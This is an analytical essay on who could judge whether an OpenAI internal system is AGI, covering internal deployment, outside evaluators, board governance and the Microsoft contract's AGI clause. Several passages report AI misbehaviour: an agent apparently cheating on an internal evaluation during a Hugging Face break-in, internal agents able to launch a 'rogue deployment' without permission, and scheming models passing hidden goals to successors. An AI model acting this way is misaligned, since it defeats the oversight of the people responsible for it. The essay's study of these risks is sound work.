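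Everyday use inside an AI company is a much worse guide than a random sample. OpenAI's staff write code, run experiments and negotiate contracts, but few of them nurse patients or repair roofs. Their work also leans towards programming, where AI is strong. Imagine a system that outperforms people at 90% of the kind of work an AI company does and at 20% of everything else. If the first kind earns 10% of all wages, the system's overall score is

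0.9 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 27%

Employees would watch it beat them nine times out of ten and might sincerely conclude that it was AGI, when it was not close.

Tests can miss things as well. Stix and colleagues point out that the science of testing is immature, so developers often discover what a model can do by using it themselves and watching early users. The same must be true of what a model can't do. Customers give a released model vague requests, leave out documents and change their minds, while an internal model is exposed to far less of this. If the two score equally on tests, there is more reason to trust the released one.

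Releasing a model lets outsiders test its developer's claims about it. In August, Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was describing the still-unreleased Astra as the "Automated AI Research Intern" that the company had aimed to build by September. Outsiders couldn't check this until Astra went on sale, when Epoch AI gave it a research task and saw it mistake its own faulty set-up for a discovery. Human interns make mistakes like that too, so Pachocki may still be right, but other people now have evidence they can use to challenge his description.

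OpenAI may even struggle to say which internal system has qualified. Customers want a product that stays the same from week to week, so companies release models in numbered versions. Kwon and Casper argue that internal systems don't face this pressure. Staff can keep retraining them, connect them to other AI systems and let them change the code they depend on, until it is hard to say where the system begins and ends. By the end of December, OpenAI could have something its researchers would call AGI but be unable to say on what day it first qualified.

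### What outsiders can observe

When a company sells a product, users, researchers, journalists and competitors produce information about it that the company doesn't control. Internal use produces almost none of this, as Kwon and Casper note, so outsiders mostly learn what the company decides to disclose. If OpenAI had kept the Poincaré papers to itself, for example, nobody else would know that it had a model capable of writing them.

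Some information about internal models still becomes public. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI confirmed it. The July break-in at Hugging Face also became public, and according to Fortune (2026), the agent responsible was apparently trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. These episodes show that a model exists and something about how it behaves, but not how well it would do a lawyer's job.

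METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the best outside view so far of AI companies' internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how staff used and monitored them. METR could publish its overall report without the companies' approval.

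But the arrangement was voluntary. METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and that companies could remove confidential details about themselves. It also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither fully defensible nor important to its conclusions, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. METR was assessing danger, so it didn't try to decide whether any model was AGI.

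Charnock and colleagues list what companies could disclose regularly. Some of it would help outsiders judge a claim of internal AGI:

- scores on public benchmarks of AI research and software engineering
- how long internal models typically run without a person steering them
- the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews
- how much of the computing power for running models internally goes to privileged systems

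A sudden rise in the last of these might mean that a company had found something worth using heavily. Competitors would see the rise too, and could respond by speeding up their own automated research. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive figures to regulators or trusted auditors. That seems a sensible compromise, although none of the items on the list would test a model on ordinary work outside AI.

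### Why internal use matters

A company that uses an advanced model only for its own research can change the outside world without selling anything. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of public products, because how a company uses its current internal model affects which models everyone else gets and when.

Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. Research didn't necessarily speed up as much, because experiments still take time. If people's work takes up half the time needed to develop a model and only that half speeds up fourfold, development goes 1.6 times as fast. That is still a large advantage, equivalent to about 19 months of progress in a year. Competitors would struggle to estimate it because they would need to know how much faster people worked and what share of the time experiments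 took.

Stix and colleagues worry that this advantage will lead companies to stop releasing their best models. An AI company that could turn hundreds of researchers into the equivalent of tens of millions might earn far more from using its models than from selling them, and selling them would help its rivals catch up. Delaney and colleagues make a similar prediction and add that this could widen the gap between internal and public models.

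OpenAI hasn't behaved this way so far. It put Astra on sale within weeks of Pachocki calling it a research intern. One likely reason is that the company needs customers to help pay for computing, on which it reportedly plans to spend about $750 billion by 2030, as eWeek noted. The prediction could still come true if a model sped up research so much that withholding it for a few months was worth more than the lost sales. Altman's forecast is a reason to take that possibility seriously, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI intends to withhold a model.

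### The dangers, and the case for keeping a model inside

Stix and colleagues focus on two ways internal deployment could go badly. In one, a company does AI research with a model that is scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The model helps write the code and choose the data for its successor, and each generation gets more access and more chances to pass on those goals. In the other, the model works as intended, but rapid progress out of public view gives a few people so much power that democratic institutions can't respond in time.

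They acknowledged in 2025 that much of this was speculative because companies disclosed so little. Better evidence exists now. METR concluded that agents inside the four companies in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made it hard to shut down, but METR expected that to change considerably within months. The Hugging Face break-in shows that an internal model can harm people outside the company, although it was not the kind of rogue deployment METR meant.

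Delaney and colleagues also warn about malicious employees. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with requests that the public version would refuse. A malicious employee could use one to plan a cyberattack, or steal the model itself. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable model. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now touch on internal use.

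Companies should not necessarily release their models sooner, because keeping a model internal prevents millions of strangers from misusing it. Delaney and colleagues also think an internal model is no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. Selling GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, would have been reckless. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Stix and colleagues themselves praise OpenAI for holding back Voice Engine, which it finished in late 2022, for over a year while it worked on safeguards.

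Whether keeping a model internal is cautious depends on what the company does with it. A model that a few safety researchers study in a sealed environment is probably less dangerous than one on sale. The same model could be more dangerous than a public one if it has permission to change the company's code and start training runs. Jain seemed to accept this when she explained why OpenAI had cancelled the release, saying that development should be safe "whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users".

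On a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, would go well for people. He wanted "limits about how fast and how far that is allowed to go" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*), and thought this more important than letting everybody use new models before OpenAI uses them for automated research. A rule that the public must always go first would have forced OpenAI to choose between selling a deceptive model and doing no automated research with it, so he has a point. But people outside the company would need access to its internal systems to know whether it was keeping to a limit on its own research, whereas they can easily see whether a model is on sale.

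## Who could decide that a system is AGI

No published rule now gives anyone the authority to decide that an OpenAI system is AGI. OpenAI used to say that its board would decide. From October 2025 its contract with Microsoft also required outside experts to verify the decision, but that requirement ended six months later with the rest of the AGI clause. The board could still formally find that a system is AGI, and probably would if the company ever declared AGI, but nobody outside the company would have to accept the finding.

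### From the board to an expert panel

In 2019 OpenAI put its new for-profit arm under the control of the nonprofit's board. In June 2023 it stated, "The board determines when we've attained AGI," as quoted in Gizmodo's *'Magic Intelligence in the Sky'*. Three of the board's six members at the time ran the company: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

That November the board dismissed Altman, who soon returned. By the following July, only he and Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, remained of its six members. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) quoted the same sentence from OpenAI's account of its structure that month. The power to recognise AGI had therefore passed to a mostly new board, which had no guide more precise than the Charter.

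Microsoft's licence would not have covered a system that OpenAI's board found to be AGI, so Microsoft had a reason to want a second opinion. In October 2025, the two companies agreed that an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration. OpenAI could still call a model AGI in public, but the claim would have no contractual effect until the panel agreed. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* therefore slightly overstates the change when it interprets the agreement to mean that OpenAI could no longer declare AGI unilaterally.

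The companies published almost nothing else about the panel. A week later, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticized the lack of criteria, public standards and any indication of who would serve. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the companies announced that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. The announcement didn't reveal the definition. The panel's members, standard of proof and procedure do not appear to have become public before 27 April, when the companies dropped the AGI clause and left the panel with nothing to verify.

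According to the announcement, the panel would begin work only after OpenAI declared AGI. It could reject a premature claim, but it apparently had no power to rule that OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it. That probably suited the dispute the companies expected, in which OpenAI would want to declare early and Microsoft would want to wait. The panel would be much less useful if OpenAI preferred to avoid calling a system AGI.

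### The candidates today

*Our structure*, OpenAI's current description of its governance, no longer specifies who decides whether a system is AGI. The table compares the people and bodies that might make that decision.

| Candidate | Legal power | Access to internal systems | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Runs the company, under its board | Full | Has forecast a yes |
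| Board of OpenAI Group PBC | Can adopt a finding for the business | Can demand it from management | Considers investors as well as the mission |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Appoints and replaces the Group's directors | Through a services agreement with the business | The Foundation owns a large stake |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can halt releases; no stated role in defining AGI | Information about safety decisions | Most members also sat on the Group's board in 2025 |
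| Outside evaluators | None beyond their contracts | Selected models and records | Need OpenAI's cooperation |
| Government institutes | No announced role in certifying AGI | By agreement with OpenAI | No commercial stake, but national interests |
| Courts | Can bind the parties to a case | Can order disclosure | None |

Altman can call a system AGI at any time, and much of the public would take that as OpenAI's position even without a formal finding. But he would be judging whether his own forecast had come true.

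The Group's board is the natural body to make such a finding because it is responsible for the business that builds the systems. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (November 2025), Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, explains that the directors are legally required to put the mission ahead of profit only on questions of safety and security. If they treated the AGI label as a commercial question, they could weigh its effect on investors too. Investors can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote.

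The Foundation's board has the strongest claim to interpret the term. Its legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is hard to do without some view of what AGI is. But it would be a poor check on the Group's board, because at the time of the restructuring all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", and promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation also held 26% of the business, then worth about $130 billion, so it would gain from any declaration that raised the company's value. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign to which Whitmer contributes, saw early warning signs that the nonprofit was not exercising the oversight it should.

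The exception in 2025 was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Kolter may attend all of the Group's board meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. His committee could perhaps claim authority to decide whether a system is AGI by treating the question as a matter of safety, since it seems to have wide discretion to interpret that term. But it would struggle to do the work, because in late 2025 it consisted of four part-time volunteers without permanent staff. Three of them also sat on the Group's board. The public might not learn the committee's conclusion, since Kolter wouldn't tell O'Brien whether it had ever held up a release.

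Outside evaluators have the right skills to judge whether a system is AGI. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company on alignment and safeguards. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. None of the four organisations has announced a plan to assess whether a model is AGI.

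Some evaluators are also more independent than others. METR says in *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* that it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work.

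OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes testing partnerships with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, covering advanced capabilities and safeguards against biological misuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* suggests that, because there are only about five leading companies, a government could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could. That is plausible for safety assessments, but a government deciding whether a system is AGI might be tempted to recognise a domestic company's achievement before a foreign rival's.

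A court could order OpenAI to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath, but only if someone sued over an issue that depended on the meaning of AGI. The most likely source of such a case used to be the Microsoft contract. The main sources left are OpenAI's legal purpose and its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can sue to enforce them. Whitmer adds that shareholders with at least 2% of the company could sue if it put profit ahead of its safety mission. Even then, a judge would decide only what AGI meant in a particular document, and would probably avoid the question if the case could be resolved without it.

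### Should OpenAI judge itself?

On a podcast in February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to credit itself with an AGI milestone, according to The Decoder. He had a stake in the matter because Microsoft stood to lose rights if OpenAI declared AGI, but he was also talking about Microsoft's own claims.

A fuller argument has three premises: the term "AGI" is vague, OpenAI gains from the answer, and outsiders cannot inspect the system. If all three are true, OpenAI can choose a convenient meaning, has a motive to do so, and is unlikely to be caught.

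The Charter definition is vague enough that today's models fail it on its strictest reading and may pass on its loosest. An independent panel would find the term just as vague, but with self-declaration, the company being judged also chooses the reading. OpenAI could largely fix that by committing to a reading before it tests anything, but its leaders have leaned toward deciding later. According to The Decoder, Altman and Pachocki said that when they reached their goal of an automated AI researcher, they would "define what that means" rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

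OpenAI has less to gain from declaring AGI than it once did. Goldman wrote in 2024 that reaching AGI would change everything to the company's advantage, citing the Microsoft contract, but that advantage has gone. OpenAI still benefits when people believe it is close to AGI, as Gizmodo argued in 2023, but it can get much of that benefit from interviews and launch events. A formal declaration would invite regulators and critics to hold the company to everything it has promised about AGI. OpenAI may do best by letting people think it has AGI without ever declaring it. So the company isn't a neutral judge, but it is no longer reliably biased towards saying yes. A declaration that would clearly hurt the company would deserve more trust than one made during a fundraising round.

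Outsiders can now inspect the system to some extent. The assessors announced in November can use unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

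Even so, the access is narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman promised independent evaluators in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

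These restrictions matter more for finding hidden misbehaviour than for deciding whether a system is AGI. Outsiders could use a secure connection to compare a model's work with human work, without seeing how the model was built or reading anyone's messages. OpenAI has already granted more sensitive access than this for safety research, so secrecy is a weak excuse for not allowing an independent test of AGI.

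Defenders of self-assessment can reply, with some justification, that a developer knows its system best. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives a version of this argument in discussing OpenAI's decision to move biological and cybersecurity risk work into the teams that build its systems. A separate assessment team may know less about the models than the engineers do. Outside evaluators also depend on developers' knowledge. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, it relied partly on OpenAI's account of the model's training and expected capabilities.

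OpenAI's knowledge of its own models is a good reason to take evidence from the company, but not to let it decide whether they are AGI. A drug company knows its drug better than the regulator does, but the regulator still decides whether to approve it. OpenAI's staff also see their models mostly doing an AI company's work, which is a poor sample of the economy. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI itself values outside assessors as a protection "against self-confirmation".

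### The October dismissals

Outsiders often learn what to look for by talking to employees. Such contact became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. When the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

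The researchers answered a week later with a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they acted within the company's norms at the time, and that policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written as it went on. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

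Wang said that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received that access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and, when she later opened a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes.

OpenAI disputes the researchers' account. In a statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI also shared, a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and denied that the company fires people for raising concerns. METR declined to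 comment.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations, and nobody has independently confirmed what it told the researchers when it dismissed them. Its statements are also hard to reconcile. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the firings to communication with METR, but NPR paraphrases OpenAI as saying that the problem "went beyond" work with an evaluator, which suggests that this work was part of it.

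Employees who don't know which conversations are allowed will probably tell evaluators less. The letter asked OpenAI to set clear rules, and the terms Apollo accepted in November include some. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. It also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These terms are clearer than what Korbak described, but they give OpenAI a good deal of control over Apollo's conversations with employees and what it can publish from them.

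### What a credible procedure would specify

The definition would first have to be detailed enough that two people applying it to the same results would reach the same answer. For the Charter's phrase, that means naming the comparison group, deciding whether cost counts, and choosing how to measure "most" work and how to treat physical tasks. OpenAI would need to publish these choices before anyone saw the results.

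The evidence should then match the claim. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state what claim the set-up was designed to test, and in its work on shared standards it calls for them to disclose the system, its tools and the resources it could use. An AGI test would also need a standard of proof, and the companies never published one for the 2025 panel. Suppose that judges compare a system with people on 400 randomly chosen tasks, with no ties. If the panel only has to think it more likely than not that the system wins more than half the time, 201 wins are enough. If it wants the usual 95% statistical confidence, the system needs about 220, so a system with 210 wins would count as AGI only under the first standard.

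The number of attempts matters as well, because a company can test every new internal model and announce only the one that passes. Imagine 20 versions that each win exactly half of the time in the long run. Even at the stricter standard, each has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 40%

OpenAI would therefore have to register each test in advance and report the failures too.

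The judges should include both AI researchers and people who know the work being assessed, since a hospital administrator can judge a staffing plan better than a computer scientist can. Their names should be public, and neither their pay nor their future access should depend on what they decide. ARC Prize set a modest example when it appointed named academics to oversee tests on unpublished tasks and audit the method. An AGI panel would need broader expertise and probably funding from outside OpenAI.

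The judges would also need access to a fixed copy of the system, with the same tools and computing power that OpenAI used to support its claim. Otherwise the company could test one version and declare another to be AGI. If the judges could not examine something important, they should be free to say so, as Apollo can under its agreement.

Finally, somebody has to be able to challenge the result. OpenAI might appeal against a refusal, or outsiders might produce evidence that the test tasks had leaked into the system's training. A second group of judges could then repeat the test with new tasks. METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in shows why a single visit may not be enough. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days at OpenAI's offices, although only two were originally planned. According to a passage quoted in a discussion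 of the report, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice because of limitations in the data they had used. A credible procedure would let investigators return without an invitation.

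## What an AGI declaration would have done to the Microsoft contract

Until April 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave AGI legal consequences. The companies rewrote the terms several times, so the effect of a declaration would have depended on when OpenAI made it. At first, Microsoft had no claim to an AGI. From October 2025, it would have kept OpenAI's commercial models but lost its share of OpenAI's revenue. Since 27 April 2026, a declaration appears to change nothing between the two companies.

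| Version | What AGI meant | Who decided | What AGI would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Charter's wording, in the singular | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence would not have covered the system |
| 2023 | The same, plus the ability to earn investors about $100 billion, according to press reports | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft's agreement on the profit test | As in 2019 |
| October 2025 | A definition the companies did not publish | OpenAI, then the expert panel | An end to exclusivity, the revenue share and Microsoft's rights to research |
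| April 2026 | No role in the published terms | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms |

The 2019 contract became public as evidence in a lawsuit, but the full terms of the later versions are not public. Most of what outsiders know about the 2023 version comes from the press, and the companies have published only short summaries of the October 2025 and April 2026 agreements.

### 2019: a licence that stopped short of AGI

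Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI said at the time that it needed money for computing power but didn't want to build a product, because that would change its focus. It planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology.

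This licence did not cover AGI. If OpenAI had built one in 2022, Microsoft could presumably have kept selling the older models it had already licensed, since those would still have been pre-AGI technology, but it would have had no right to the new system or its successors. Willison describes the clause more broadly, saying that the arrival of AGI would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" fits the narrower reading better, though both readings would have led to much the same result within a few years, because few customers would keep paying for models that far behind.

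*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the 36-page contract became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's future. The contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter's definition with "system" in place of "systems", so a collection of narrow programs would not have counted.

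The definition was otherwise as vague as the Charter's. Vagueness matters more in a contract than in a mission statement because it gives power to whoever applies the definition. According to Fortune (2025), only OpenAI could apply this one. Microsoft could probably accept this in 2019, when it had invested relatively little and few people expected AGI soon.

### 2023: the $100 billion threshold

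By early 2023 Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI, and it had much more to lose from an early declaration. The 2023 agreement added a financial test. The Information, as quoted by Willison, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Wired reported in June 2025 that the contract used the term "sufficient AGI" for this standard and that Microsoft had to agree that a system met it. This fits Fortune's account if OpenAI alone decided whether a system met the Charter's definition of AGI.

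The figure came from OpenAI's structure at the time, which capped investors' returns and left the rest to the nonprofit. In a joke scenario from 2023, the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's board paying investors their capped return, parting ways with them and running the company for humanity. The profit test protected Microsoft from a worse outcome, in which OpenAI parted ways with it before having a system capable of earning that return.

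In planning documents from early 2023 that came out at the Musk trial, Microsoft targeted a $92 billion return on its OpenAI investment, about seven times what it had invested (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment*, 2026). That is close enough to the $100 billion threshold to suggest that Microsoft's own return made up most of it, although a planning target isn't necessarily a contractual maximum.

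The words "only when" make $100 billion in profit a necessary condition for AGI, not a complete definition, although people often say that OpenAI defined AGI as that amount of profit. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the contract as adding the profit test to the existing requirement that AGI outperform people at most commercially valuable work. A system that met the profit test through advertising but could do nothing else would not have qualified as AGI.

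If the reported wording is accurate, the test also concerned the *ability* to earn profits, so OpenAI could have met it while still losing money. A mining company is in a similar position when it owns valuable ore but hasn't dug any up. The Decoder wrote that the threshold could be many years away because OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, but that doesn't follow under this wording. OpenAI would have needed only a convincing profit forecast, though Microsoft would have had strong reasons to dispute it.

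A more basic problem is that profit depends on competitors as well as on the system. If OpenAI had a system that could do work worth $1 trillion a year at negligible cost, and nobody else had anything like it, OpenAI might charge a tenth of what the work is worth and earn $100 billion in a year. If three rivals offered systems just as good, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running them, and OpenAI might never earn that much. The same system would count as AGI in the first market but not in the second. The test made sense as protection for investors, but it was a poor way to describe what a machine can do.

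One conflicting report suggests that Microsoft would have lost little from an early declaration, but later events make this doubtful. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. However, Fortune reported that Microsoft worried about OpenAI declaring AGI prematurely on the basis of one high-performing model. And when the companies announced new terms in October 2025, they said that Microsoft's rights "now" included models built after AGI, which implies that they hadn't before.

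### October 2025: what a verified AGI would have ended

The agreement of 28 October 2025, which accompanied OpenAI's restructuring, added the requirement described in the last section that an expert panel verify any AGI declaration. It also reduced what Microsoft stood to lose from one. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover post-AGI models, subject to unspecified safety guardrails. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) correctly concluded that Microsoft would no longer lose all its access the moment OpenAI reached AGI.

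AGI would still have had three costs for Microsoft:

- Its rights to OpenAI's technology would have stopped being exclusive. So would Azure, its cloud service, as the home of OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI would have stopped owing it a share of new revenue.
- It would have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research, which otherwise lasted through 2030.

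A declaration would also have helped Microsoft in one respect, by lifting limits on the computing power it could use for some of its models. The agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models had to stay within those limits. OpenAI described the limits as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they may not have constrained Microsoft for some time.

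The published terms are inconsistent about the trigger. Exclusivity lasted until "AGI", the computing limits until OpenAI declared AGI, and the revenue share until the panel verified it. Taken literally, if OpenAI declared AGI in January and the panel agreed in June, Microsoft would have been free of the limits in January and kept earning its share until June. It is less clear what would have happened to the limits if the panel had disagreed. The contract itself may well be more precise than the published terms, which are a bulleted list on a website.

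### Research IP and an internal AGI

The rights to research matter most for an internal system. The agreement defined Research IP (intellectual property) as the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its models and systems, and OpenAI gave "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example. For other models, Research IP excluded the architecture, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running and fine-tuning the model. Microsoft kept its rights to those in any case.

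Microsoft's rights to a model therefore depended on what OpenAI meant to do with it:

| | Before the panel verified AGI | After the panel verified AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Model for sale | Exclusive rights | Non-exclusive rights, through 2032 |
| Internal model | Rights through 2030 at the latest | No rights |

*OpenAI has an AGI problem* pointed out at the time that Microsoft could get even models OpenAI intended only for itself. The summary gives no timetable for handing models over, so Microsoft's legal right to a model did not necessarily give it access as soon as training finished. Still, under these terms OpenAI had no clear legal way to keep an unreleased model from Microsoft before 2031 except to have the panel verify AGI.

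Altman forecast an internal AGI by the end of 2026. If OpenAI had built one that December and declared nothing, Microsoft would have kept its rights to it for another four years. If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had agreed at once, those rights would have ended immediately. But if OpenAI had then put the model on sale, it would presumably have stopped being internal, and Microsoft would have regained rights to it through 2032.

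To keep an AGI from Microsoft before 2031, OpenAI would therefore have had to declare it and also not sell it. This incentive to withhold an AGI conflicts with OpenAI's mission to spread the benefits of AGI, and it would have added to the reasons Stix and colleagues give for expecting companies to withhold their best models. The incentive was probably weak in practice, because OpenAI needs the sales.

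Defining an internal model by OpenAI's intentions would also have caused disputes. OpenAI meant to sell GPT-6.1 Astra but cancelled it after safety tests. If the October terms had still applied, OpenAI could have called it an internal model from the day it was cancelled, and Microsoft could have replied that OpenAI had built it as a product. The label would have made little difference to Microsoft's access before verification, but whether Microsoft had any rights to the model afterwards could have depended on it.

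### How the clause ended

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said the October terms still applied. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence and its revenue share, which included revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud companies. The contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved also stayed the same.

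The companies have not said whether that definition still included the $100 billion test. The October restructuring had replaced investors' capped returns with ordinary shares, which have no cap. A test based on the capped returns would have needed either a fixed figure or a new basis.

Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argued that the opaque terms and the huge sums at stake made a contractual dispute almost inevitable. The dispute that led to new terms was about cloud computing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information, OpenAI planned to offer products on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried this might breach their contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves over several weeks.

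According to the February statement, Azure was the exclusive host of OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which retain nothing between requests. But an agent that works on a project for days needs to remember what it has done, so as OpenAI sold more agents, the companies would probably have argued more about which products the exclusivity covered.

The new terms, which Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, do not depend on AGI. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a revenue share through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage is the same as before, but the total is capped. OpenAI published the same terms.

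Neither company explicitly announced that the AGI clause was gone. Willison inferred it from the phrase about technology progress, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, read the phrase the same way. Strictly, the phrase applies only to the payments, but the licence now has a fixed end date and no stated AGI condition, and exclusivity, which used to last until AGI, has already ended. Brockman's remark in September that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract is better evidence than any reading of the summary, because he is OpenAI's president.

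The status of Research IP is less certain because the April summary doesn't mention it. Microsoft's special rights to research may have lapsed, or they may continue under parts of the October agreement that the companies didn't change. If they do continue, Brockman's remark suggests that AGI no longer ends them. The phrase "models and products" could also cover internal models, but in October the companies used it for something separate from research. So it isn't clear whether Microsoft now has any right to a model that OpenAI keeps internal.

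### A worked example of the payments

This example is invented, except for the contract terms and the reported rate and cap. OpenAI earns $50 billion every year and owes Microsoft 20% of it, or $10 billion. The expert panel verifies AGI on 1 January 2028.

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI owes no share of anything it earns after that date. It might still be paying Microsoft, because the agreement spread payments over a longer period, but those payments would be for revenue from earlier years. Under the April 2026 terms, verification is irrelevant, and OpenAI owes up to $10 billion for each of 2028, 2029 and 2030, for a total of up to $30 billion before any reduction from the cap.

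The companies have not published the cap or the percentage. The Information reported in May that the original rate was 20%. It also reported, citing a single unnamed source, that the cap is $38 billion, according to MT Newswires' *OpenAI Poised for $97 Billion in Savings Through 2030* (2026). If that cap covers everything owed since the start of 2026, OpenAI would owe $20 billion for 2026 and 2027 combined, $10 billion for 2028, $8 billion for 2029 and nothing for 2030.

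| Share owed on revenue from 2028 to 2030 | AGI verified on 1 January 2028 | AGI not verified by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 terms | $0 | $30 billion |
| April 2026 terms, if the cap is never reached | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| April 2026 terms, with a $38 billion cap from 2026 | $18 billion | $18 billion |

The panel's decision was worth $30 billion in this example under the October terms, but it is worth nothing under the April terms, whatever the cap. The $18 billion depends on when the cap is assumed to start. If the cap also counts payments from before 2026, less would remain for the later years.

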